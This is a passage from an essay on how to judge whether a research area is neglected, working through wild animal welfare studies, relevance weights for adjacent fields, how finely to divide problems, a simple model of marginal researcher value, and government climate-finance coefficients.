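The wild animal case is a better test of the comparison because here people say the research itself is missing. Ecologists and conservation scientists have studied wild animals for generations, and if their work already covers the animals' welfare, then research on it is not neglected.

In *Quantifying the neglectedness of wild animal welfare* (2023), Michaël Beaulieu set out to check this. He first searched Google Scholar for "wild animal welfare" and found 844 results, only 7 per cent of which emphasised the phrase in the title or abstract. Because researchers might use other words or publish in neighbouring fields, he then reviewed research articles from 2013 to 2022 in eight journals. Three publish animal welfare science (*Animal Welfare*, the *Journal of Applied Animal Welfare Science* and the welfare section of *Animals*), and five cover conservation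 (*Animal Conservation*, *Biological Conservation*, *Conservation Biology*, *Conservation Physiology* and *Oryx*).

He used a different measure for each group of journals. In the welfare journals, he counted articles on wild animals, meaning animals studied in their habitat or caught there and studied in captivity. These made up 6 per cent of the articles. In the conservation journals, he searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "welfare", "wellbeing", "sentience", "emotion", "affective state" and "compassionate". About 1 per cent of the articles contained one. "Welfare" or "wellbeing" made up 90 per cent of the matches, "compassionate" 6 per cent and "sentience" 4 per cent. "Conscious", "subjective experience" and "affective state" never appeared.

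Beaulieu then looked at physiological markers, such as hormone levels, which can give clues to how an animal is faring. Only 22 per cent of the welfare studies on wild animals used them. A typical study measured glucocorticoids, a group of stress hormones, in a mammal. Mammals make up only about 0.1 per cent of animal species, and the link between these hormones and welfare remains unclear. In the conservation journals, only 3 per cent of the articles with physiological measurements mentioned welfare in the title or abstract. Beaulieu concludes that the neglect of wild animal welfare is a "stubborn fact". He suggests that scientists may find welfare harder to assess in the wild than in captivity, and may doubt whether many wild animals, especially invertebrates, have experiences.

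The method's main weakness is that it relies on welfare terms. An ecologist may spend years studying starvation, parasites, injuries or fear of predators without writing "welfare" in an abstract. The 3 per cent figure can even support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that conservation scientists often take measurements relevant to welfare in papers that a search for welfare terms would miss.

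The choice of journals also matters. The sample leaves out *Applied Animal Behaviour Science*, one of only six journals in which Phillips and Molento found more than 100 articles from welfare centres, and it includes no journal devoted to wildlife disease. Other errors lead to overcounting. The 6 per cent includes wild animals in captivity, and "wellbeing" in a conservation paper may refer to the people who live near a nature reserve.

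A small share of a large literature can also be a lot of papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the welfare journals had published 4,000 articles in the decade and the conservation journals 10,000. Six per cent of the first figure is 240 and 1 per cent of the second is 100, for a total of 340 articles. A new subject with a single journal of its own might have 60 articles, all of them on topic. Wild animal welfare would look far more neglected than the new subject if judged by shares, although it had more than five times as many articles. If 6 per cent of the 21,139 publications that Phillips and Molento found were about wild animals, that would be nearly 1,300 publications, which gives a rough idea of the real scale. Applying the ITN framework requires an absolute quantity like this, which a percentage alone doesn't provide.

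Beaulieu is also the research manager of Wild Animal Initiative, which exists to promote research on this subject and so has an interest in the result. This is a reason to check the choice of journals and search terms, which a sceptic could do by repeating the search with different ones.

The study is still good evidence that few people are connecting animal welfare with conservation, but not that few papers contain useful data. Even if the search missed four out of every five relevant conservation papers, the share would rise only to 5 per cent. Scientists who study welfare rarely study wild animals, and conservation scientists rarely present their results as welfare findings.

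### The case for welfare biology

*The Case for Welfare Biology* (Soryl, Moore and colleagues, 2021, *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*) offers an explanation for the gap. It argues for a new discipline that would study welfare in every creature that has it, whatever the creature's relationship to humans, in order to improve that welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a discipline in 1995.

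Soryl and colleagues argue that neither animal welfare science nor conservation biology will adequately study the welfare of wild animals. Animal welfare science grew out of public concern about farms, and its researchers mostly try to improve conditions in cooperation with the industries that use animals. When they study wild animals, they usually look at zoos or at the effects of human activities such as pest control. Conservation biologists do study animals in nature, but their field values species and ecosystems and tends to put them above individual animals. Soryl and colleagues also doubt the common assumption that wild animals do well as long as their habitat survives, because most animals produce far more young than can live to adulthood, and many of those young may die painfully soon after birth.

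Soryl and colleagues use the leatherback turtle to show what kind of research is missing. A female may lay thousands of eggs in her lifetime, and most of the young die early. If someone protected the hatchlings from predators, more turtles would grow up, but the predators might go hungry, and other animals would face more competition for food. To find out whether the animals were better off overall, a scientist would need the methods welfare scientists already have for assessing welfare and the population models ecologists already have. Someone would also have to add welfare to the model as a variable, and Soryl and colleagues say that the research needed for this does not yet exist.

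This account explains convincingly why the question falls between two fields, but it is a less convincing reason to leave those fields out of a count of existing work. A biologist who records how many hatchlings die on a beach gets the same number whether the aim is to save the species or to reduce suffering. Soryl and colleagues partly accept this, since they want the new discipline to combine the skills of the old ones. They also mention existing proposals to join conservation with concern for individual animals, but object that these assume life in an undisturbed ecosystem is good enough. So a newcomer would have many methods and plenty of data to draw on, but few attempts to answer the question itself.

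Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative estimates that building an academic field usually takes 50 to 80 years, and the organisation hopes to do it in 15 to 20. If he is right, academics might well take up the subject without help, but only after most people working today have retired.

### When the adjacent field has the same aim

The comparison is strongest for wild animals. Conservation scientists observe them constantly but rarely ask how well the animals' lives go, because they are mainly concerned with whether the population survives. This shows that a question can be neglected even when a large field studies related ones. Anyone who claims that a question is well studied because economists or lawyers work on related questions therefore needs a further reason.

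The case of caged hens gives no such support to a claim of neglect. If someone now proposed a research programme on the suffering of hens under a new name, and called it neglected because nobody else used that name, a critic could point to decades of research by people who wanted to know the same thing for the same reason. Campaigns for hens might still be short of money, but that would not make the research neglected.

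Anyone who uses this comparison to defend another area should therefore say which of these cases it resembles. Economists who run trials of aid programmes want to know what helps poor people most, and population ethicists want to know which outcomes are better. In relation to global priorities research, both groups look more like the scientists who study hens than like conservation biologists. A government economist who counts only effects on one country's citizens is closer to the conservation biologist, with useful methods but a different view of whose interests matter. Animals are an extreme case because most people give their interests very little weight, which easily explains why so few researchers have taken them up. If the adjacent field already cares about the people who would benefit, a defender needs another explanation for the gap.

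When another field shares a research area's aim, an assessor has good reason to search that field's publications before calling a question neglected. But the shared aim doesn't prove that the work exists. A thorough search in early 2023 for studies of electrical stunning for shrimp would apparently have found one experiment, with six animals for each method.

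## Which part of a large field counts as work on the problem?

Someone who finds 20,000 papers related to a research area still has to decide how many of them to count as work on the problem. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) helps by distinguishing three definitions of neglectedness in use. On the first, a cause is neglected if more resources would lead people to carry out more promising interventions. On the second, it is neglected if the person judging it cares about it much more than the rest of society does. On the third, used in the ITN framework, neglectedness is measured by the number of people or dollars going to the problem. Oesterheld expects most people to rely on the second or third because they are easier to measure, but thinks these matter only as signs of whether promising work remains.

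An economist's or ecologist's work should count to the extent that it has already made progress that a newcomer to the problem would otherwise have to make. A relevance weight expresses this as the average contribution of someone in the adjacent field divided by that of someone working directly on the problem. If the weight for economists is 0.01, a hundred economists contribute as much as one direct worker.

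The average weight doesn't show how contributions are spread across a field. A field of 1,000 people has a weight of 0.01 if every member contributes 1 per cent as much as a direct worker. It has the same weight if ten members contribute as much as direct workers and the other 990 contribute nothing. In the second case, a newcomer should find those ten and read everything they have written.

### Five tests of relevance

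The questions below help set the weight. They work best when applied to one part of a discipline at a time, such as the literature on a single method, because the answers differ from part to part.

1. Do the researchers ask the same question? A trial of a stroke drug shows whether the drug helps stroke patients. Someone who studies the causes of ageing wants to know why strokes become more common with age, and the trial could succeed without bringing that answer any closer.

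2. Do they share the assumptions that matter, such as how far ahead to look and whose welfare counts? An economist who discounts future benefits at 3 per cent a year values $1,000 of benefit in 200 years at less than $3 today. If the paper lists the benefits year by year, a reader who rejects discounting can redo the sum in an afternoon. If the model stops at year 50, the reader needs a new model. Whose welfare counts can matter just as much. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that people concerned with the long-term future should consider all sentient beings, so a forecast of human welfare alone would answer only part of their question.

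3. Could someone use the results as they stand? An ecologist's table of how many young birds starve each spring would help someone who studies wild animal suffering, but that person would still have to judge how bad starvation is for a bird. Practical methods may not transfer either. In the comments on *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020), a reader asked whether animal advocates could reuse their existing methods to help baitfish, the small fish that anglers put on hooks. The post's author doubted that campaigns against companies would work, since they require companies with customers who care about animals, but thought that lobbying legislators might.

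4. Would the results change the decision at hand? According to 80,000 Hours, cancer causes 8 per cent of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7 per cent. A paper that corrected malaria's share to 2.9 per cent would be no help to someone who only wants to know which disease does more damage. The same paper might matter to a health ministry planning its malaria budget.

5. Would the field reach the question soon without help? If a research council has just announced a large programme on it, a newcomer may bring the answer forward by only a year. Oesterheld also thinks that future contributions matter, and 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to account for them. It does say that academics are most likely to neglect new fields and questions that fall between two disciplines.

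A yes to any of these questions is a reason to think the area less neglected, but the answers can't simply be added up. A body of work that could not change the decision deserves almost no weight in it, however well its question matches. Results that need converting can still deserve a high weight, because converting them may take a month, while collecting the data again would take years. A different question or assumption matters mainly because it makes results harder to use or less likely to affect the decision.

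### Why a shared aim settles little

Work in an adjacent field can count even if the people doing it don't share the newcomers' aims; farmers' records of hen deaths do, for example. Asking only whether the two groups share an aim would be simpler, but it would miss such work.

A shared aim doesn't guarantee that the work counts, either. In the comments on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023), Arepo noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022 and was "fairly keen not to end the world". One could therefore count all of that money as spending on AI safety. Carl Shulman replied that total spending on AI safety was a few hundred million dollars, and that Google DeepMind's technical safety team had only a few handfuls of people. Arepo then argued, more convincingly and without appealing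 to aims, that nobody should dismiss programmers' work in advance, because they spend their working lives trying to get code to do what they want.

Arepo is right that job titles can't show which work counts, but the tests of relevance answer most of that question. Almost all of what Alphabet's staff did in 2022, such as selling adverts, would not have changed a decision about how to control very advanced AI. Shulman named three kinds of work that might have: training models on human feedback, attacking them to find their weaknesses, and forecasting AI progress. Shulman thought that people worried about catastrophe already made up a noticeable share of the people working on these subjects. If so, a careful count would have added far less than $203 billion.

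People can also sincerely share an aim but leave the best work undone. Linsefors and Amber Dawn imagine a world in which charities spend as much on disease as they do now, but on less effective solutions. Mass vaccination is neglected in that world even though everyone wants fewer sick children.

### How finely to divide a problem

Linsefors and Amber Dawn propose counting the people and dollars that go to a particular solution instead of to the whole problem. They give nuclear war as an example. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but only a small fraction of that amount on preparing for the famine that could follow. Such preparation includes the charity ALLFED's research on producing food without sunlight.

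They also see something "fractal" in the relation between problems and solutions, because each solution raises further problems. Mass vaccination is a solution to disease, but someone then has to work out how to deliver the vaccines and persuade people who distrust them. Each of those problems has its own solutions.

One objection is that any area looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave an example in the comments that narrows from international development to global health, malaria, malaria nets, and finally malaria nets in a particular village. Most villages have no researcher dedicated to them, but that doesn't make each one a promising new research area.

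Shulman answers that the effects of dividing a problem into small parts cancel out. Suppose a country of a billion people has a uniform programme of cash payments, and someone divides it into a million towns of 1,000 people. The payments in each town do a millionth as much good as the whole programme and receive a millionth of the money, so the value of an extra dollar is the same. The division misleads only if someone counts the resources for one town but the importance for the whole country. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that people must assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem.

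The cancelling depends on the pieces being alike, and dividing a problem into unlike pieces can reveal a real difference between them. Suppose two solutions could each do half the good of solving a problem, and charities spend $99 million a year on one and $1 million on the other. Suppose also that the two work independently, and that doubling the money for either solves the same share of its half. The value of an extra dollar spent on either solution is then proportional to its importance divided by the resources it already receives.

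| What one counts | Importance | Resources ($ million) | Importance ÷ resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| The popular solution | 0.5 | 99 | about 0.005 |
| The unpopular solution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One tenth of the unpopular solution | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the whole problem would undervalue a dollar spent on the unpopular solution by a factor of 50, which supports Linsefors and Amber Dawn. Dividing that solution into ten equal parts would not improve the estimate further.

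People disagree about how much the finer division matters in practice. Arepo thought effective altruism had begun with it, since global health was not neglected but malaria nets and treatments for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, were. Shulman disagreed, citing rough estimates that a dollar given in cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much direct good as a dollar of consumption in a rich country, while a dollar spent on nets does over 1,000 times as much. If these figures are about right, deciding to help the global poor at all accounts for a factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash adds a further factor of ten or somewhat more, which is still well worth having.

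Work on one solution can also make another less important. Another commenter, John Salter, pointed out that if other people make nuclear war less likely, research on food for a nuclear winter is less likely to be needed. An assessor who counted only the food researchers would miss this effect.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, who works in biotechnology, is suspicious of neglected solutions to crowded problems because people may have left them alone for good reason. The commenter was applying for a job at a company that made sensors from aptamers, which are molecules that bind to specific other molecules. The company had almost no competitors in aptamer-based sensors but a great many in assays, the tests that detect or measure a substance. A customer who needs a test can presumably buy any kind that works, so the larger count is the relevant one for judging the company's prospects. By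 the same reasoning, a new method for answering a research question competes with every other method that could answer it.

Todd himself saw a cause as just a cluster of solutions that people group together because they require the same knowledge and connections. Where to draw its boundaries depends on the decision being made. 80,000 Hours uses clusters that suit someone planning a career, and Open Philanthropy used ones in which its grantmakers could specialise. Narrow clusters allow more precise choices, but they are a less reliable basis for long-term plans because the best solutions change.

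The most useful reply to the granularity problem is that which work to count depends on the decision being made. A donor deciding whether to pay for one more study of shrimp stunning should count the existing studies on that topic. A student choosing a doctorate should count researchers across much more of animal welfare science, because the student may work on several species over a career and compete with those researchers for jobs. Both can be right about neglectedness even if their counts are very different.

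The reply leaves room for abuse, since someone can pick whichever decision makes a favourite area look neglected. Writing down the decision before counting anything would limit this. So would defining the alternatives equally narrowly, so that nobody compares "malaria nets in Kenya" with "education".

### The rainforest mistake

Judging solutions also requires much more knowledge of a field, as an example from Linsefors and Amber Dawn shows. They accepted that climate change as a whole is not neglected, but wrote that only "a lonely few organizations" were preserving rainforests and other stores of biomass, and named Cool Earth and the Carbon Fund. The commenter jackva replied that this was "very wrong empirically" because almost nothing in climate philanthropy was as well funded as natural solutions.

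Funding figures support jackva. Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues (2024) tracked about $16 billion that foundations gave between 2019 and 2023 to limit climate change, in a ClimateWorks Foundation report called *Funding trends 2024*. Forests, clean electricity, and food and agriculture were consistently the three best-funded sectors. The report's regional averages for forests add up to about $286 million a year, or roughly 9 per cent of the foundation money it tracked. Total climate giving has grown since then, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026*.

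jackva also recalled that conservation philanthropy was larger than all of climate philanthropy. Esmaeili and colleagues counted only grants for limiting climate change, so their figures can't confirm this. If it is true, the total for forests is probably higher still, because some conservation money will protect forests without appearing in a count of climate grants.

In jackva's view, the mistake made little difference to the post's overall argument. That seems right, since a solution can be neglected even if this one is not. But the mistake shows a risk in judging neglectedness by solution instead of by problem. The two authors were right about the whole problem, whose funding is widely known, but wrong about one of its parts. Judging solutions means replacing one familiar total with many unfamiliar ones, and an outsider may have heard of only a few of the organisations involved. Someone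 could try to keep the example by counting only what Cool Earth does differently from other forest charities, but they would then have to rate its importance lower to match.

### How to check a field from outside

An outsider can avoid some of these mistakes by searching the literature. The search starts with the words that specialists use for the question. For food after a nuclear winter, these might include "crop yield", "low light", "volcanic winter" and "food security". A paper known to be relevant is a good source of terms. If the list lacks an important word, the field will look emptier than it is, as probably happened when Beaulieu searched conservation journals for welfare terms. Terms that are too broad cause the opposite error, since "food security" alone would return thousands of papers on ordinary poverty.

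The next step is to find a recent review article, read the relevant papers it cites, and look for later papers that cite those. This can fail when two groups study the same thing without citing each other, because the citations lead only to work by the group where the search began. Review articles also tend to leave out questions that their field considers marginal, which may be the ones an outsider cares about.

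The searcher may also tire before finding the relevant work. Before publishing, saulius wanted to read everything written on neglectedness to check that the post's main point, about setup costs, was new, but got tired and gave up. A month after the post appeared, a reader pointed out that Oesterheld had already made a similar point, and recommended Oesterheld's post as a "neglected (!) article".

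A team called omniscience.academy built an app that displayed the number of articles in each field and subfield, hoping it would help people judge how neglected each one was. Such a total can show that a subfield is large, but someone still has to read the articles to find out how many bear on the question.

An assessor can estimate how much of a field is relevant by drawing a random sample of its papers and applying the tests of relevance to each. The sample has to be random because the most cited papers are rarely typical. The main weakness of this method is that a small sample can miss relevant papers when they are scarce. If 1 per cent of a field's papers are relevant, a sample of 50 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Finding none in 50 is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of almost 6 per cent, which would be nearly 600 papers in a field of 10,000.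 Finding none in a sample of 300 would lower that upper limit to about 1 per cent.

The quick correction about rainforests shows how valuable specialists can be in pointing to work that a search has missed, but they can also mislead. Someone who has spent twenty years in a field may think it covers a question that it only touches on, while people who raise money for a new area have a reason to describe it as empty. Others don't know the earlier work. For example, the people who heard saulius's argument about setup costs before it was published called it good and novel. It is therefore better to ask specialists for the three papers closest to the question than to ask whether their field has covered it. The assessor can then read the papers and judge.

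The last step is to estimate a range for the relevance weight. If 6 papers in a random sample of 200 are relevant, the share in the whole field is probably between about 1 and 6 per cent. If a relevant paper also contributes between a tenth and a half as much as a typical paper by a direct worker, multiplying the two low figures gives a weight of about 0.001, and multiplying the two high ones gives about 0.03. This assumes that researchers in the field and direct workers write papers at about the same rate.

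The high end is about 30 times the low end. A single figure would be more precise, but it would hide how little the assessor knows. People usually make such ranges too narrow, especially when they have just spent weeks on the search. Having two people score the same papers independently can help guard against this. If one finds 6 relevant papers and the other finds 20, they probably disagree about the question itself and should settle that before they estimate anything.

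The direct work needs a cautious estimate too. Even obscure problems usually have some group working on them, so 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. On its scoring scale, that equals about ten full-time staff.

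## How much does the choice of what to count change the estimate?

The relevance weight could be anything from 0.001 to 0.03. A small model can show how much the value of an extra researcher changes across that range, and so how much the uncertainty matters. Its numbers are invented, though the headcounts resemble those for space governance, which concerns the rules for what people do beyond Earth.

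### Five researchers and 450 neighbours

Let d be the number of people working directly on a problem, a the number in the adjacent field, and w the relevance weight. The effective amount of work is then

S = d + w × a

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so all this work together is worth k ln S, where k is the problem's tractability if we set its importance to 1. One more direct worker is then worth about k/S.

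Now let d be 5, a be 450 and w be 0.02. The 450 people in the adjacent field contribute as much as nine direct workers, so S is 14 and a newcomer who works directly on the problem is worth k/14.

An assessor who counts only the five direct workers, and leaves tractability at k, gets k/5, which is 2.8 times too high. An assessor who counts everyone equally gets k/455, which is 32.5 times too low. The two agree on every headcount, but their estimates differ by a factor of 91.

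The 80,000 Hours scoring system, in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, gives a sense of how serious these errors are. If two problems' total scores differ by 4 points or more, the organisation is reasonably confident that one is better to work on, and it treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. In this example, counting only the direct workers adds 0.9 points, which would rarely change the conclusion, while counting everyone subtracts 3. The two counts therefore differ by 3.9 points, almost enough to make the organisation reasonably confident in choosing between two problems that would otherwise be tied.

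### When a narrow count gives the right answer

80,000 Hours counts only direct work. In the model, this convention gives exactly the right answer if the assessor lowers tractability from k to k × d/S, which here is k × 5/14. Dividing that by the five direct workers gives k/14 again. Tractability should be lower because adding 1 per cent to the direct staff adds only about 0.36 per cent to the effective work, since the adjacent field's contribution doesn't change.

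In practice the organisation asks what a doubling of direct work would achieve. Going from five direct workers to ten raises S from 14 to 19, which is worth 0.31k. If there were no adjacent field, the same doubling would be worth 0.69k. The adjacent field therefore cuts the tractability estimate to 44 per cent of what it would otherwise be, or by about 0.7 points. (This isn't quite 5/14 because a doubling is a large step, and it measures the average value of five newcomers instead of the value of the first.)

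The assessor must make the correction only once. If they set S at 14 and also lower tractability to k × 5/14 because economists have already tried the easy ideas, the result is k/39, which is 2.8 times too low. Making no correction puts the estimate off by the same factor.

Adding up the effective work is safer when direct work is very scarce. If nobody works directly on the problem, the narrow method multiplies a tractability of zero by an infinite neglectedness, which is undefined. Adding up the effective work still gives an S of 9, so the first direct worker is worth about k/9.

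The figure of k/455 correctly gives the value of adding one person picked at random from the existing mix of five direct workers and 450 others. A research council that expanded all the relevant departments in proportion would get about this much from each new post. A newcomer who intends to work on the problem itself is worth 32.5 times as much. So a critic who counts a whole discipline to show that one more researcher would achieve little has estimated the value of adding a typical member of that discipline, rather than someone who would work directly on the problem.

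### A dispute about the weight

The table shows how the results change with the weight while the headcounts stay at 5 and 450. It uses k = 100 to make the values easier to read.

| Relevance weight | Effective work (S) | Value of one more direct worker | Counting only direct workers is too high by | Counting everyone is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | correct | 91 times |
| 0.001 | 5.45 | 18.3 | 1.1 times | 83 times |
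| 0.005 | 7.25 | 13.8 | 1.5 times | 63 times |
| 0.011 | 10 | 10 | 2 times | 46 times |
| 0.02 | 14 | 7.1 | 2.8 times | 32.5 times |
| 0.05 | 27.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 times | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 10 times | 9.1 times |
| 0.5 | 230 | 0.43 | 46 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 455 | 0.22 | 91 times | correct |

The adjacent field contributes as much as the direct workers when the weight is d/a, which is 5/450 or about 1.1 per cent. Well below that point the weight hardly matters, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent lowers the value of a newcomer by only a quarter. Well above it, the value falls almost in proportion to the weight, and raising the weight from 10 to 100 per cent cuts the value to about a ninth. If an assessor refuses to estimate a weight, the narrow count is the smaller mistake as long as the true weight is below about 9.5 per cent.

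Moving the boundary between direct workers and the adjacent field doesn't change S if the weights change with it. Suppose the average weight of 0.02 comes from nine members of the adjacent field who contribute as much as direct workers, while the other 441 contribute nothing. If those nine were counted as direct workers, the area would have 14 direct workers and an adjacent field with a weight of zero, so S would still be 14. It would also be 14 if the adjacent field consisted of 50 economists with a weight of 0.1 and 400 lawyers with a weight of 0.01.

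People who argue about whether the 450 "count" are therefore mostly arguing about w. Critics who include them all set w to 1, while defenders who ignore them set it to 0. Few people would defend either value if asked, since it is hard to believe that every economist contributes as much as a specialist or that none has ever written a useful paper. Once both sides name a weight, they can settle some of their disagreement by reading a random sample of the field's papers.

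Anyone making this estimate will still have a range, and should report it as one. With a weight between 0.001 and 0.03, a newcomer is worth between k/18.5 and k/5.45. The weight is uncertain by a factor of 30, but the value by a factor of only 3.4, because the five direct workers count fully whatever the weight is. The value depends more on the weight when the adjacent field is much larger. With 45,000 people in that field, the same range of weights gives between k/1,355 and k/50, a 27-fold difference.

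A donor may not need even this much precision. Suppose the alternative is an equally important and tractable problem with 12 direct workers and no adjacent field, where a newcomer would be worth k/12. The first problem is the better choice if its S is below 12, which means a weight below 1.6 per cent. That figure is within the range of 0.1 to 3 per cent, so reading more papers before deciding would be worthwhile. If the alternative had 30 direct workers, the first problem would be the better choice at any weight in the range, and more reading could not change that.

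### Weights that governments already use

Governments meet the same difficulty when they report how much of their foreign aid deals with climate change. An irrigation project may be partly about drought and partly about farm incomes. Donors classify climate as a principal aim of each project, a significant but secondary aim, or not an aim. Most then count a percentage of the project's cost as climate aid, depending on the classification.

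The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) lists the percentages of project costs that donors on the organisation's aid committee count as climate finance. Of the 30 donors that replied, 20 mainly use fixed percentages. When climate is a project's principal aim, all of them count the full cost except Switzerland, which counts 85 per cent. They differ much more when climate is a secondary aim. Canada counts 30 per cent of the cost, Norway 40 and Japan 50, while Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count all of it. Canada would therefore report $100 million of these projects as $30 million, while Poland would report the full $100 million.

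Some donors instead judge projects one at a time, and tend to get lower figures. For projects where climate is secondary, the most common share at France's development agency is 22 or 23 per cent. In Finland it is 20 per cent for adapting to climate change and 10 per cent for limiting it. The Netherlands examined some of its larger programmes of this type and gave them between 1 and 27 per cent, instead of its usual 40. The donors fund different projects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a single weight chosen for a whole category may be too high.

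Counting whole projects can greatly inflate a total. The OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) gives the example of a World Bank commitment of $61.2 million to a transport project in Meghalaya, in north-east India. The bank attributed 8 per cent of it, or $4.9 million, to climate. Counting the full amount would have overstated the climate money by a factor of 12.5.

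These percentages measure what the money is for, not how much it helps to solve the problem, so they are unsuitable as relevance weights. But they are public, so a reader who thinks Poland's figure is absurd can take the project data and redo the sum at 30 per cent. Someone who reads that a research area has "almost nobody" working on it usually can't tell what weight the writer gave to everyone else.

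### Mistakes in rough estimates

The model shows how miscounting affects an assessor's estimate, but not how people come to miscount. Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201*, describes several ways quick ITN calculations go wrong and admits to having made one of the mistakes. It is an informal forum post and doesn't survey published estimates, so it can't show how common the mistakes are.

The most relevant mistake is to define the problem broadly when judging importance and narrowly when judging neglectedness. Lizka's example is improving how institutions make decisions. An assessor might ask how much good would follow if the world's key institutions became much saner, then count only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". This leaves out everyone else whose work makes institutions saner, so the assessor expects more easy opportunities than there are. In the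 model, this corresponds to combining the full k with a count of five.

Lizka would define the problem by the work being counted and reduce its importance to match. One could instead count all the work that helps with the broad problem, or keep the narrow count and cut tractability heavily. Lizka accepts any of the three as long as the estimate is consistent. This fits the model, where multiplying either importance or tractability by 5/14 has the same effect on the estimate.

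People can easily count too narrowly because they notice only the method they use or the funders they know, and forget work that others did in the past or will do later. According to *ITN 201*, the risk of undercounting is greatest when a problem has unclear boundaries and many kinds of work contribute to solving it. Most of the research areas that critics compare with a large academic field fit this description.

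The post describes another mistake, which Lizka calls the "cause-stuffing pump", in which an assessor makes the problem bigger. Suppose a programme would vaccinate 100 people, and the assessor redefines the problem to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom the programme can't reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because almost nobody is trying to reach them. The assessor then cuts tractability by at most a factor of 100, following a rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by no more than about that much. The programme now looks at least ten times better, although it will vaccinate the same 100 people. Tractability should have fallen by as large a factor as importance rose.

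The same rule of thumb, that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, can mislead someone who counts only direct workers when the adjacent field is very large. With five direct workers, 45,000 people in the adjacent field and a weight of 0.02, S is 905, so an assessor who counts only the five has to divide tractability by 181 to correct the estimate. An assessor who trusts the rule will think this reduction excessive and make a smaller one, and the area will look more neglected than it is. The rule may be sensible when tractability refers to all the work on a problem, but it sets no limit when tractability refers to a small part of that work.

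Comparisons between areas can also mislead because people often compare only a slice of the resources, such as one country's spending in one year. Lizka gives the example of comparing American spending on farmed animals with American spending on wildlife conservation. If the slice contains half of all the work in one area but only a twentieth in the other, the comparison will be wrong by a factor of ten. Headcounts at named organisations are slices too, and might include most of the people who prepare for asteroid impacts but very few of those who study institutions.

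Assessors can also underestimate neglectedness. When someone finds a new approach to an old problem, counting all the earlier work in full hides the opportunities the approach has opened up, but ignoring that work is also wrong because some of the easy results have already been found. Lizka compares this with fracking, which made new deposits of oil and gas accessible, so one could estimate its value by looking only at those deposits. For a research area, assessors can estimate how much of the adjacent field's work bears on what the new approach can reach, and weight that work between 0 and 1 accordingly.

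*ITN 201* recommends testing an estimate's sensitivity by changing several inputs together, as a person with a different outlook would, because the errors tend to push the estimate in the same direction. A sceptic might think that the adjacent field has 900 people, that the weight is 0.05, and that the problem is half as tractable as its supporters believe. That makes a newcomer worth k/100. An enthusiast who finds only 200 relevant people and gives them a weight of 0.005 gets k/6. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17, compared with 3.4 when only the weight was varied. Lizka trusts the method most for comparing narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes, and worries that elsewhere it can turn into "conclusion-laundering", in which people get their own opinions back as numbers.

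### Limits of the model

The size of every error above depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns are constant, it doesn't matter whom one counts. Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet model of researchers who work on all the problems at once gives a case in between. In it, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowers their marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns predict. If marginal value always fell at that slower rate, the estimate from the narrow count would be 1.7 times too high instead of 2.8, and the estimate from the count of everyone would be 5.7 times too low instead of 32.5. Cotton-Barratt doubts that real fields behave this way, because solving problems usually raises new ones. The factor of 1.4 also rises to 1.9 when the model has 200 problems instead of 100.

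Returns can also fall faster than the logarithmic rule predicts. If marginal value were inversely proportional to the square of S, the estimate from the narrow count would be almost 8 times too high. For problems where most of the benefit arrives only when the last part of the work is finished, no smooth curve gives a sensible value for one more worker.

The model also includes only people working now, not what their predecessors found. This omission can change the estimate more than the choice of weight does. Suppose the five direct workers began five years ago and the 450 others belong to a field that has been the same size for 40 years. The direct workers have put in 25 years of work in total and the adjacent field 18,000, which is equivalent to 360 at a weight of 0.02. The effective total is then 385 years, and counting only direct work overstates the value of another year by a factor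 of 15 instead of 2.8. The true factor is probably lower because old findings go out of date, but an old field is likely to have used up more of the easy results than its present headcount would imply. Expected future work also reduces the value of adding someone now. If 20 more direct workers would arrive in time to matter anyway, S rises from 14 to 34, and a newcomer is worth less than half as much as before.

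Finally, the model treats workers as interchangeable apart from the weight, so it assumes that an adjacent field that does as much good as nine direct workers also uses up as many of the newcomer's opportunities as they would. But economists might make progress on a problem through tax policy while leaving the legal questions untouched, and a lawyer who joined the five direct workers would then be worth nearly k/5, as the narrow count implied. An assessor who sets the weight by the field's contribution could therefore underestimate the newcomer's value. The formula also can't represent a field whose data or methods make the newcomer's work easier, because every extra person in the adjacent field lowers the newcomer's value.

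## Does a large field nearby make new work less valuable or more?

A large field can make a newcomer's work less valuable by using up the easy results, or more valuable by supplying data, methods and trained people. Much depends on why researchers in the field left the question open. If thousands of able people avoided it because they couldn't see how to answer it, a newcomer will probably do no better, but easy results may remain if the work just wouldn't have helped their careers.

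### What economists would rather study

Economics provides good evidence that a profession can neglect work its own members value. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) identified 53,779 active researchers from about 177,000 articles in 400 leading economics journals and invited them all to take a survey in 2020. About 15 per cent took part. The main analysis covers 7,794 people and gives more weight to groups with lower response rates, so that the sample resembles the profession in gender, region, field and publication record.

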